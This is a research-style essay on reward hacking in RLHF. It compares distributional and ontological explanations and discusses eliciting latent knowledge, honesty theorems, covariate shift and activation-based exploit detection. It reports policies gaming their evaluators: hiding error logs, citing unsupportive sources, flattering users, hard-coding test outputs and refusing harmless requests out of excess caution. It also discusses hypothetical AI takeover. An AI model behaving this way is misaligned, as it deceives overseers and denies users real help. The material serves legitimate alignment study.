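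*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) proves a general version of the result. In its model, the labeller sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares outcomes by their expected value under that belief, using the Bradley–Terry formula. If a given history always produces the same observation, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns how good each history looks to the labeller, and the optimal policy under that learned reward is the one that looks best to the labeller. More labels of the same kind would only bring the learned citation score closer to 1.6.

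Knowing exactly what the labellers believe doesn't fully solve the problem, because their choices reveal only an average of their values. Suppose they believe a citation has a 90% chance of supporting its claim. Values of 2 for a supporting citation and −2 for an unsupporting one then average to 1.6, but so do values of 1 and 7 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7). People with either set of values would make the same choices, so no algorithm could determine from the choices alone whether they want citations to support the claims. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity.

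Lang and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated assistant that installs software and can keep error messages out of the log its labeller reads. When the labeller was too trusting, standard RLHF taught the assistant to hide errors. In a second task, where the labeller was too suspicious of a silent log, standard RLHF taught the assistant to produce long logs that the labeller didn't want. A version of RLHF that took the labeller's beliefs into account found the best policy in three of four settings where standard RLHF had not. Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck, because the theory predicted that ambiguity would remain in that setting.

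The result also assumes that labellers don't know how the policy behaves. A labeller who knew exactly how it behaves, and reasoned perfectly, would give correct scores on average without observing anything. In the citation example, anyone who knew that the policy had started citing sources that don't support its answers would value a cited answer at −2. The exploit therefore depends on a belief that was accurate for the old policy but is wrong for the new one, whose answers look the same but less often have good sources.

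### Missing information and missing concepts

The labellers in the citation example know what it means for a source to support a claim, but they lack information because they can't open the source. If they could, the two kinds of citation would score 2 and −2, and the exploit would disappear.

Now suppose they can open it. The answer claims that a supplement prevents heart disease. Its source could be a trial that randomly assigned people to take the supplement, or a survey that found less heart disease among people who already took it, who may have been richer or more careful about their health. A labeller who doesn't understand the difference between correlation and causation could read the source in full and score the answer 2 whichever source it cited. This labeller lacks a concept, so more access to the evidence wouldn't help, but a lesson in statistics might.

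Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that steers by a camera and by LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. A person receives both feeds but lacks the categories needed to recognize objects in the LiDAR's clouds of points, so the drone may know far more about the objects around it. This isn't the strictest kind of mismatch, because the person understands shape and distance and could ask the drone how far away a wall is.

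Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, express a similar distinction mathematically. They define a person's ontology as a function that gives each course of events a list of numbers, each measuring how strongly one feature is present. The value of a course of events is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by how much the person likes the feature. A second function gives the features that the person believes are present after an observation. The two functions can differ because the person saw too little, or because the person saw everything but couldn't work out a feature, such as whether a long mathematical proof is correct.

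Someone who can't check a proof still has the concept of correctness, so this is a lack of skill more than a missing concept. Strictly, a missing concept would be a feature that isn't on the person's list. Lang and Forré define value using only the features on that list, so in their framework a missing feature can't affect the goal directly. That assumption rules out a mismatch between policy and labellers, at least where the labellers' own values set the goal.

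Most of the published illustrations turn out to be about missing information:

| Illustration | What the evaluator lacks | Strict mismatch? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hand held in front of a ball | A second camera angle | No |
| Error messages kept out of a log | The messages | No |
| Hacked camera in a vault | A reliable view of the room | No |
| Subtle bug in code, or a flaw in a long proof | Skill or time to find it | No |
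| LiDAR points that a person can't read | Categories for the evidence | In part |
| Sabotage through unknown physics | A concept of the method | In part |
| Forecasts of society built on unfamiliar abstractions | The concepts behind the forecast | Yes |

The sabotage and forecasting examples come from Christiano and colleagues. The sabotage corrupts a computer's memory through a property of transistors that no human understands, so people would lack a concept of how it worked, though they would know what sabotage is. In the forecasting example, an imagined AI system predicts society without ever representing what individual people believe or want.

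Strictly speaking, only a missing concept is an ontological mismatch, and both of these cases are hypothetical. The experiments that Lang and Forré cite involve real training or real models, but they concern other gaps. In one, a simulated overseer couldn't tell whether a policy had reached a diamond or a ghost, and the policy learned to approach the ghost. In another, a language model altered a file without its simulated evaluator knowing. Lang and Forré also cite experiments in which models misled labellers who lacked time or expertise. These experiments are good evidence that policies exploit what evaluators fail to notice, but they only weakly support the claim that a difference in concepts is the cause.

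### Eliciting latent knowledge

If a system knows something that its evaluators can't see, an obvious remedy is to ask it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows even when nobody can check the answer. Christiano and colleagues posed it in 2021 at the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment.

Their example is a more elaborate version of the diamond vault. A network predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, people judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan whose video looks best. That plan might replace the diamond with a fake. The network could hardly predict the video accurately without representing the replacement somewhere. Developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the network's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on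 its pedestal. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to judge, and hope it learns to translate the internal state into answers instead of simulating how a human would answer.

Christiano and colleagues proposed ways to make this more likely and then looked for a conceivable case in which each would fail. One proposal was to have a person stage break-ins that would fool other people, and to train the reporter on that person's account of what happened. A reporter could do well in this training by simulating a human who never overlooks anything, and it would still miss the sabotage that uses physics people don't know. The next proposal was to use AI assistants to teach people that physics, but this might take far more computation than training the original network did. Finally, people could adopt the network's own world-model, but it might contain nothing that corresponds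 to a diamond, and they would then no longer know how to answer the question.

The hacked camera that starts this series is a case of missing information. Christiano and colleagues introduce missing concepts only after assuming that people can learn whatever other people know. A direct translator is therefore needed well before the series reaches a strict mismatch in concepts.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for solutions. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, and gives a counterexample to each main family of ideas. One proposal relied on the idea that small changes in the world should produce small changes in honest answers. For example, in a series of thefts, a thief might put a false picture in front of the camera faster each time, until the switch happens between two frames. A human simulator would report every theft until the switch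 became invisible and then suddenly report that all is well, while a direct translator would give nearly the same answer throughout. Developers could penalize sudden jumps, but they would need to measure how similar two situations are, and the network's internal state may not show this. If the network stored its beliefs as sentences, adding "not" would be a small change in its state but a large one in the world it describes.

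The method sets a deliberately high standard, because one conceivable failure is enough to reject a proposal. A counterexample shows that a strategy is not guaranteed to work, but gives little indication of how often it would fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues did not think it very likely that there would be a clean difference in basic physics, such as a network modelling the world as vibrating strings while people think in particles. They worried more about messy differences that people might not recognise as concepts at all. They were also unsure whether matching the two world-models made up half of the remaining difficulty or only a twentieth.

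Some evidence supports the premise that models know things they don't report. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that researchers can locate truth-related directions in a model's internal activity without labelled examples. But people already have the concept of truth, so if anything, these findings suggest that models and people share at least one important concept, and that the difficulty is getting models to report what they know.

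### A theorem about honest answers

Friedl and colleagues formalize the ELK problem and prove an impossibility result. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable answer under the system's own world-model. During training, an evaluator makes its best guess at the truth and rewards the system for agreeing. These guesses are always right in training but wrong in at least one situation outside it. If the training method doesn't favor any of the systems that perform optimally in training over the others, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

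The proof compares two goals, telling the truth and agreeing with the evaluator. Both goals produce the same answers in training, so a system's behaviour there can't show which one it has learned. For example, a system trained on correctly labelled code might learn to predict whether code is correct, or whether a human engineer would call it correct. These predictions differ only for bugs the engineer would miss, and the training data contains no such bugs.

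A companion theorem covers in-distribution errors, which the evaluator makes during training. If the system can learn to predict these errors, repeating them earns more reward than telling the truth. Under some technical conditions, every system that performs optimally is then dishonest. This result is stronger than that of the other theorem, which shows only that dishonesty may occur.

The paper's abstract states that no feedback-based strategy that looks only at behaviour can guarantee honesty, but the formal theorem also assumes that training doesn't favour any of the systems that perform equally well. Real training probably does, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, tends to find some solutions more readily than others that fit the data equally well. If it reliably favoured honest systems, the theorem wouldn't apply. Whether it does is the same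 open question as whether c or c* is easier to learn.

The theorem doesn't directly support the ontological account, because its proof assumes that the system and its developers use the same variables. Friedl and colleagues make this assumption explicitly to set ontology mismatch aside. The theorem shows that correct feedback in training doesn't determine how a system will behave elsewhere. Similarly, Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same labels can score new responses differently. In the theorem, the evaluator's mistakes also occur outside the training distribution, which is consistent with the distributional account. Those mistakes could result from a missing concept or from a problem unrelated to concepts, such as a blocked camera.

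A real mismatch in concepts might make the problem harder to state. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be if nothing in the system's world-model corresponded to the question. The intended map c would then have no obvious definition, so developers couldn't say which system they were trying to train.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes a method in which developers train a language model with evaluators ranging from weak to strong and tell it how reliable each one is. In deployment, they ask the model to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. No ideal evaluator is available in training, so the method's success depends on how the model extrapolates from the imperfect ones.

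### Whether concepts we lack can matter

Some of what a policy represents may have no counterpart in human concepts. For example, its plan might depend on microscopic machines of a kind nobody has thought of. The human world-model has no concept for them, so even the intended map c leaves them out. A person who asks whether humans are still in control may then get a reassuring answer even though the machines are in a position to take over.

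Christiano and colleagues argue that faithful answers in human terms may be enough even in this case, which looks like the strongest one for worrying about mismatch. On their view, events that people have no concepts for matter only through effects that people can understand. If people stay safe and free to learn, they can find out about the machines later and decide then what to do. If the machines harm them, the harm must eventually take a form that people understand. For example, if machines nudged people's brains towards making more paperclips, each decision would look random, but people could recognise the lean towards paperclips over many decisions.

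Christiano and colleagues illustrate the idea with people who believe that bad air causes flu. If ten guests fall ill after a party, an AI system should be able to tell these people whether it was the usual illness or a poisoning, without having to explain viruses. They can understand that difference despite their mistaken theory of disease.

Slow manipulation is harder to address. An advertiser with great foresight might choose a ten-second advert that leads a viewer to devote their life to paperclips five years later, without the viewer ever noticing anything wrong. Christiano and colleagues accept that answers in human terms wouldn't reveal this. They tentatively suggest comparing many possible futures that looked equally good to the person beforehand, and distrusting a conclusion the person reaches in only a few of them.

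The argument also depends on people being able to see the effects. If the microscopic machines hack the cameras, people won't see harm that they would otherwise understand. The hacking may be obvious in the system's world-model while everything looks normal in the human one. This is the original problem with c*, and it arises even when people have every concept they need. Corrupted observations, which are a case of missing information, are therefore a more serious difficulty for the labellers than missing concepts.

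The objection is weaker when the evaluator is a reward model. People can wait for consequences and change their minds, whereas a reward model scores a response immediately, using whatever categories it learned in training. Those categories may also be much cruder than the labellers', as they may well have been in the smallest of Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models. An effect that people understand can change the model's score only if it shows up in the labels and the network can represent it.

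## The case that the two accounts describe one problem

A reward model that wrongly scores a new kind of response may have lacked labels for it or lacked a category for it. The two failures can look identical from the outside, and perhaps they are. Stuart Armstrong, an AI-safety researcher, suggested something close to this in a short post in January 2016. *Ontological Crisis*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, lists the post alongside de Blanc's paper.

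### Extrapolating from partial data

Armstrong compared an agent in an ontological crisis with an agent that behaves well in its training environment and badly outside it. Both have learned to react to regular features of their surroundings and then lose those features, the first because it discovers that they were never what it took them for, and the second because its surroundings are different. Armstrong tentatively concluded that both errors are imperfect extrapolation from partial training data.

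A commenter on the post thought that the two problems need different solutions. If an agent keeps labelled examples, it can use them to redefine an old concept after its ontology changes, because the features it relied on are still there and only have to be computed differently. Outside the training environment, the examples may not determine what the agent should do, and then only more data will help, however capable the agent is.

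De Blanc's agent that keeps a region at a set temperature shows how this could work. Suppose it has kept sensor recordings from a thousand rooms, each marked as too cold, right or too warm. After switching to quantum physics, it can describe the same recordings in the new variables and look for a quantity that separates the three groups. It can do this without a map between the two theories, but it needs the raw recordings, since descriptions written in terms of the old theory's atoms might no longer refer to anything.

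So a change of ontology need not cause a failure, but redefining a concept from stored examples is itself an extrapolation. In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong pointed out that physicists' concepts of energy before and after relativity differ but are clearly continuous. Suppose an agent's goal refers to kinetic energy, and its stored examples all involve objects moving at up to 1% of the speed of light. The old and new formulas agree on every example to within 0.01%, but at 87% of the speed of light the new formula gives about 2.7 times as much energy. The commenter's remedy therefore works for familiar cases, but Armstrong's description fits unfamiliar ones like this, where the examples don't settle which quantity the goal should refer to.

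In RLHF, the stored examples are the labelled comparisons. Developers can use them to train a new reward model with a richer ontology, and Gao and colleagues did find less overoptimization with larger proxies. But retraining can only recover distinctions that affected the labellers' choices. If labellers never noticed whether a source was a trial or a survey, the new reward model would not learn that distinction from their comparisons either.

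### Failing to generalize, or generalizing in an unwanted way

The same disagreement came up in the comments on John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). In the post, Wentworth looked for the one belief that best explains why he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, have such different expectations. His candidate was the natural abstraction hypothesis, which, if true, means that most human concepts have a faithful and fairly short translation into the ontology of a powerful AI system. Wentworth expects the hypothesis to hold, but gives Yudkowsky about a 10 to 20% chance of being right to reject it.

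In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky made the narrower claim that an AI system might well have something like our concept of an electron, but is less likely to share concepts whose boundaries depend on the mind using them, such as "easy to understand". Yudkowsky counts human values among these. Yudkowsky also guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably aim a system at an intended goal, even when a short translation of that goal exists. Wentworth replied a year and a half later that a system might have the concept "easy for a human to understand", because it helps predict people, and still use it very differently from how people do.

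Elsewhere in the comments, Wentworth described an imaginary AI system that models the whole world with quantum fields. It can predict what people will do without using concepts such as "person" or "company". Another commenter, dxu, used this system to explain what might go wrong in *All of dxu's Comments + Replies*. While a human overseer is present, the system only has to predict a real person's approval. When nobody is there, something else has to stand in for approval, which could be almost anything that coincided with approval during training.

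Ebenezer Dukakis replied that this sounded a lot like "it might fail to generalize", and asked whether progress on generalization would then make alignment easier. dxu preferred the word "malgeneralization", because the system would keep making accurate predictions, without visible errors, but would have extended its goal in a way nobody wanted. For example, developers might train it to match a philosopher's judgements, and it might learn to predict the sound waves in one part of the philosopher's room. Both goals give the same predictions until the philosopher leaves. Dukakis objected that developers hold back some data to catch such mistakes. dxu answered that the held-back data come from the same source, so the philosopher is in the room for those too.

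dxu is right that a system can predict everything accurately and still pursue the wrong goal. But the example doesn't need an alien ontology, because "the sound in that room" is an ordinary human concept. It is a case of underspecification, which Eisenstein and colleagues found in reward models with nothing exotic about them. Dukakis made a similar point, arguing that the imagined system's trouble came from its near-omniscience, which a system with ordinary abstractions could also have. An ontology does affect which of the many rules that fit the labels a network will learn most easily, and dxu agreed that the outcome depends largely on such tendencies. Both of them were therefore describing a rule that fits the labels and goes wrong beyond them, and a strange ontology is one possible cause.

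Neither of them offered an experiment, and dxu doubted that one was possible, because the failures would happen when no overseer was around. Reward models are easier to test, since people can label an optimized policy's outputs afterwards if they can judge them. The gap is also reversed, because the imagined system has a far richer ontology than its overseers, whereas a reward model that a policy exploits probably has a poorer one.

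### Leaving out something that matters

A view between the two accounts is that the proxy goes wrong because it omits relevant features. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a person who values a fixed list of attributes and a robot whose reward depends on only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources.

In one of their examples, the designers of a content recommendation system care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality. The amounts below are made up to fit this limit, and none can go below zero.

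| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. They also show that the damage has no limit if, roughly, an outcome can't remain good for the person while any attribute becomes extreme, and the omitted attributes can fall far enough.

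In the citation example, the ontological account did not explain why the policy would prefer the worse of two answers that scored the same. Competition for resources can explain this. When answers are limited in length, a policy can use its words for polish or for qualifications, and a reward model that detects only polish will push it towards polish.

The distributional account explains this model less well. The model has no labels, so there is no training distribution to leave, and the proxy measures revenue and engagement correctly in every state. The final state is unlike the starting one, but more data on revenue and engagement would not help.

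Designers can omit a feature even when they have the concept. They know what community well-being is but leave it out because it is extremely hard to measure, so what they lack is information. The proxy has no variable for well-being, so it lacks the concept in the strict sense. A trained reward model could also represent a feature but ignore it because the feature never varied between the responses in a labelled pair.

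The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, a general theory based on omission. What people want depends on many features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, and an evaluator compresses these into a single score. Different behaviours then get the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one might score the same, and optimization then moves the policy towards the fabricated proof because it is easier to produce. As policy and evaluator adapt to each other, they may also settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

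The hypothesis unites the two accounts partly by including both. Wang and colleagues attribute compression to limited model capacity, checks that cover only the final outcome, and restricted context windows. Limited capacity could leave a reward model without a concept, whereas the other two causes deprive it of information. Wang and colleagues also include the distributional account when they write that strong optimization moves the policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered.

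Overoptimization can also happen without compression. In the earlier example where only length mattered, the reward model gave every length a different score, so it merged nothing, yet optimizing against it still ruined the answers. Merging is also often harmless, because even a perfect reward model gives equally good answers the same score. It does harm only when the merged answers differ in quality. The hypothesis is useful for organizing known failures, but it doesn't predict whether more labels would have prevented a particular failure.

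### A difference that statistics can detect

Statisticians have a well-developed theory of covariate shift, in which the inputs in use are distributed differently from those in training but the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, found that the right response depends on whether the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters expresses the true relation.

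With enough data, ordinary maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the training labels most probable, is sufficient for a well-specified model. For a misspecified model, it works better to weight each training example by the ratio of how common its input is in use to how common it is in training. According to *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023), a model fitted without these weights can differ drastically from the best one for the inputs seen in use.

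Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short derivation of the well-specified case. The true parameters have the best expected fit on every input, so they also have the best average fit, whichever inputs are common. In a misspecified model, parameters that fit some inputs well may fit others badly, so the best compromise depends on which inputs get the most weight.

The length example can show both cases. Quality there was L − L²/8, with L in hundreds of words. Suppose a reward model can only give scores of the form aL, and it learns the number a from unlimited comparisons by labellers who choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Two answers of lengths x and y differ in quality by (x − y)(1 − (x + y)/8) and in score by a(x − y), so the value of a that fits this pair exactly is 1 − (x + y)/8. For lengths spread evenly over a range with midpoint m, the least-squares value of a is 1 − m/4.

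| Labelled lengths in words | Learned a | Where the policy ends up, if it can write 0 to 800 words | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 200 | 0.75 | 800 words | 0 |
| 600 to 800 | −0.75 | 0 words | 0 |
| 0 to 800 | 0 | No preferred length | 1.33 on average if lengths stay evenly spread |

The Bradley–Terry loss would give somewhat different values of a in the first two rows, but with the same signs, and exactly zero in the third.

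No choice of labels makes this reward model right everywhere. Training on short answers makes it score longer answers higher, while training on long answers does the opposite. Over the full range the two effects cancel, so the labels with the best coverage produce a score that doesn't depend on length. A score of the form aL also has no peak in the middle, so optimizing it can never lead the policy to the best answer, at 400 words.

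Now suppose the reward model can give scores of the form aL + bL². Unlimited labels from any of the three ranges would give a = 1 and b = −1/8, which is correct at every length. With limited labels, it still matters which lengths are labeled, but only because some lengths are more informative. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that the error shrinks roughly as Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where n is the number of labels and the matrices I_S and I_T measure how much information an average example gives about the parameters in training and in use, respectively.

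Treating the Bradley–Terry curve as a straight line makes I_S and I_T easy to calculate in the length example. To score answers of 0 to 800 words equally well, developers who labelled only answers of up to 200 words would need about 1,200 times as many comparisons as developers who labelled the whole range. If every comparison were between a 100-word and a 200-word answer, no number of comparisons would be enough, because they would reveal only the sum a + 3b.

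The two accounts make different predictions about what more labels will do. If a reward model lacks only labels, more of them will bring its scores closer to the truth everywhere, as long as they are varied enough to determine its parameters. If it can't express the truth, more labels will bring it closer to a compromise that depends on which responses are labelled.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe this behaviour in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The change in a response's log-probability serves as its score. In their example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, but the policy has a single parameter, and near its starting point it can only give them scores of α, −α and 0, for some number α.

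If most comparisons are between the responses worth 0 and 1, DPO learns an α of about 1, and the best response gets the lowest score. If most are between the responses worth 1 and 2, α is about −0.5. The best response then ranks first, but the response worth 0 ranks above the one worth 1. No value of α ranks all three correctly. These errors remain even with unlimited clean data and a starting policy that gives all three responses equally often, so missing coverage can't explain them. Gopalan and colleagues propose adding auxiliary variables, which let the method express more reward functions. In their tests with language models, this matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

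Real reward models are harder to classify because the answer probably depends on what the network can learn from its labels and pretraining. That is much harder to establish than whether a formula can include an L² term. Misspecification can still be a concern even though a large network can in principle express almost any function. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) discuss a similar argument in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* and reply that overly complex models have huge variance, so practitioners have to settle for a moderately complex one.

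Covariate shift also requires the relation between inputs and outputs to stay the same, and whether it does can depend on the concepts we use to describe the inputs. In the citation example, suppose the description records only that an answer cites a source. When the policy switches to sources that don't support its claims, the inputs as described stay the same but their average worth falls, so the relation has changed. If the description also records whether the source supports the claim, each kind of answer keeps its worth and only the share of supporting citations changes, which fits the definition of covariate shift.

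So the same exploit can be off-distribution in the policy's ontology and ordinary in the evaluator's. Armstrong's claim that the two problems are one is true for someone who can use the policy's variables. An evaluator that lacks them can't detect the shift, let alone give more weight to the right examples, so the claim is little help to it.

### Sorting failures by what repairs them

A more practical way to tell the causes apart is to ask what developers would have to change to stop the exploitation.

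| Repair | What was wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More labels | The existing labels did not settle the score | Comparing 400-word answers with 800-word ones |
| A more expressive reward model | The labels held the answer, but the model could not express it | Adding an L² term to aL |
| Better observation | Labellers could not see what mattered | Letting them open the cited source |
| New concepts | Labellers saw the evidence but had no category for it | Teaching them why a trial differs from a survey |

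If the distributional account is right, we would expect more labels to fix the problem. Giving the labellers new concepts addresses an ontological mismatch between them and the policy. A more expressive reward model could remove the same kind of mismatch between the reward model and the policy, but it might also just fit a better curve to a variable the old model already had, as the L² term does. Better observation addresses missing information. None of these four repairs would correct labellers who enjoy flattery, because those labellers would have to judge differently.

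One failure may need several of these repairs. In the earlier supplement example, the labellers didn't understand why a trial is better evidence than a survey. Suppose they also can't open the sources, and the policy cites only surveys. They would need both access to the sources and a lesson in statistics before their labels began to favour trials. The reward model would still need the text of the source as input, enough capacity to tell a trial from a survey, and enough labelled pairs in which that difference decides the choice.

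One repair can also make another necessary. Adding the L² term allows the reward model to be right at every length, but if the labels stop at 200 words, it needs far more of them to score longer answers correctly. Developers would have no reason to look for the missing term if the policy never wrote more than 200 words, because a score of aL fitted to short answers ranks them all correctly.

Trying the repairs one at a time can therefore mislead. In the supplement example, developers would see no improvement if they only collected more labels, only enlarged the reward model, or only opened the sources, so they might wrongly rule out each cause in turn. A better test would be to make all the repairs together, then withdraw them one by one to see which withdrawals bring the exploit back.

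## What the reward model's internal representations show

Developers can also look for the cause of a failure inside the reward model, without repairing anything. Each layer turns the response into a list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer takes as input. The model computes the score from the last layer's activations. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, that last list has 4,096 numbers, while the score is a single number, so two responses with the same score can have very different activations.

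This lets researchers ask whether exploited responses produce different activations from ordinary responses, and whether those activations distinguish exploited responses from good ones even though the score doesn't.

### What each account predicts

If the policy has only left the training distribution, exploited responses should have activations far from those of the labelled responses. If the reward model lacks a concept, their activations can resemble those of labelled responses, just as the map c* gives a faked success and a real one the same interpretation. The distributional account also allows the reward model to represent the relevant difference, because the labels may never have determined how much that difference should count. The ontological account, applied to the reward model, requires the difference to be missing from its activations.

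Neither observation would be decisive alone. Suppose again that a policy cites sources that don't support its claims and picks the ones with the most impressive titles. If those titles are grander than any in the labelled data, the answers will have unusual activations. But the answers are bad because the sources don't support the claims, and the reward model may have no concept of that. Ordinary activations wouldn't settle the question either, since a policy that exploits the labellers' taste for flattery also writes familiar-looking responses. And a classifier that can detect from the activations whether a source supports a claim may be combining simpler features that the reward model never combines.

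### Measuring how unusual a response is

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that compresses each response into 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. Its training favours numbers that predict the labellers' choices and penalizes any other information about the response. They compared responses from four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning, on 15 datasets. GPT-4 marked which of the later responses were exploits.

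They measured how unusual each response was with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how features vary together. If s is the compressed response, and μ and Σ are the average and covariance matrix of the starting policy's compressed responses, the distance is

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

As a small example, we can describe each response by its length and the number of distinct points it makes, both in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. Longer responses usually make more points, so we assume the two have a correlation of 0.9.

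| Response | Length | Points made | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with many points | +2 | +2 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.12 |
| Long, with few points | +2 | −2 | 2.8 | 8.9 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

Both responses are the same straight-line distance from the average, but the starting policy almost never writes a long response with few points. A response's p-value is the share of the starting policy's responses that would be at least as far out if they followed a normal distribution. Miao and colleagues count a response as an outlier if its p-value is below 0.01, which in this example means a distance above about 3.

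Exploited responses were consistently outliers across all four models and 15 datasets. The policy's other responses stayed close to those of the starting policy. The share of outliers was low early in training and then rose sharply. The groups overlapped heavily when measured by straight-line distance, so the exploits seem to stand out in directions where the starting policy's responses hardly vary.

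The distributional account explains this well. If length and number of points go together in every labelled pair, the labels show that responses with more of both are better, but not which of the two makes them better. A reward model that gives higher scores for length will rank those pairs well but overrate a long response with few points. The paper proves a version of this for scores that are a weighted sum of fixed features. Roughly, the gap between the estimated score and the lowest score compatible with the labels is proportional to the Mahalanobis distance.

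The proof assumes that the labelled responses come from the starting policy. In the experiments, the labelled data came from two public Anthropic datasets, but the starting policies were trained on ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared ChatGPT conversations. The distance therefore measures how far a response is from the starting policy's typical responses, which may differ from how far it is from the labelled data.

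In the robotics experiments in *CriticHack*, the robot opened the wrong drawer in 14% of its runs before any optimization. The reward model gave those runs an average score of 0.61, almost as high as the 0.64 for successes and well above the overall average of 0.32. Training against these scores raised the share of wrong-drawer runs to 25%. The exploit was already within the starting policy's distribution, so a test based on distance from that policy would probably have missed it. It could still have been off-distribution for the reward model, and the paper traces the error to training data with too few examples of the right action on the wrong object.

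### Whether ordinary reward models show the same pattern

Miao and colleagues found the pattern only in their compressed representation. In the activations of a standard reward model, responses were more scattered, and outliers did not reliably correspond to exploits. This comparison is less precise than the main result because it rests on a two-dimensional map that preserves close neighbours better than large distances. Still, developers can't assume exploits will look unusual in the reward models they normally use.

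The main result is harder to interpret because the most pronounced outliers came from policies trained against a standard reward model, while the compressed model was the one that represented them as unusual. Both models learned from the same preference data, so those labels were enough to bring out the difference, but the standard model did not represent it as distance between responses. Policies trained against the compressed model provide more direct evidence. Some exploits still occurred, mainly on prompts about harmful requests, and these were also outliers, so the same network represented responses as unusual and still scored them too high.

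The p-values need some caution because, before calculating them, the researchers applied a further mapping that makes exploits easier to tell apart and dropped starting-policy responses that lay outside a high-probability region. The 0.01 threshold is therefore not a true false-alarm rate.

A bigger limitation is how GPT-4 labelled the exploits. Its instructions named three faults: severe repetition, refusing a harmless request out of excessive caution, and straying far from the question. A reader would easily notice all three. A fluent answer with a misleading citation would have counted as normal, and if its activations were ordinary too, it would have made the labels and distances appear to agree more. So the study gives good evidence that crude exploits produce unusual activations, but it can't test the ontological account's prediction that some exploits look fine.

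The effect of compression is, if anything, more informative than the distances. Compression helped even though it removes information, which it shouldn't have done if policies exploited the standard reward model because it lacked concepts. Outliers multiplied late in training when the compression penalty was weak, but not when it was strong enough. For Llama 2 on helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the responses of the policy trained against the compressed model in 58.5% of comparisons and those of the policy trained against the standard model in 13.9%, with ties in the rest. The compressed model was about as accurate as the standard one on held-out pairs from its own datasets (73.7% against 73.6%), but more accurate on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions (46.9% against 40.6%). At least for these exploits, the standard model seems to have been vulnerable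 because it relied on features it should have ignored, such as length.

### Finding what the score ignores

A reward model might represent a response's fault even when its activations are not unusual overall. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, looked for such cases in three kinds of exploit. These were sycophancy (abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees), padding, and gaming code tests, for example by writing the expected outputs into the program. For Llama 3.1, they plotted responses with a proxy reward above 0.85:

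| Exploit | Genuine responses | Exploitative responses | Exploitative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 32 | 74 | 70% |
| Padding | 10 | 109 | 92% |
| Code gaming | 2 | 303 | 99% |

Within this range, the two groups' scores overlapped heavily, but their activations separated. The code-gaming result is weak because two genuine responses are too few to show where genuine responses lie.

A larger test used 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with a proxy reward above 0.85. The average reward was 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits. The researchers had also trained a classifier, a separate neural network that estimates the probability that a response is genuine from the reward model's activations. Its estimates averaged 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploits. GPT-4's estimates, based on the text alone, averaged 0.78 and 0.34, so much of the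 difference was visible in the text.

### Testing the result for circularity

How the researchers chose their training examples could have produced some of this separation. For each prompt, they measured the direction in activation space from the response the labeller rejected to the one the labeller preferred. They selected exploits partly because the direction from the rejected response to the exploit was different, and they used alignment with the preferred response's direction as the vertical axis of the plot that separates the two groups. Exploits selected this way will sit low on the plot whatever the reward model represents, and the preferred response has perfect alignment by definition.

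Beigi and colleagues tested the classifier for this problem. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen genuine response gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen exploit. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Detector | Normal test | Test with alignment reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the arrow alone | 0.64 | 0.43 |
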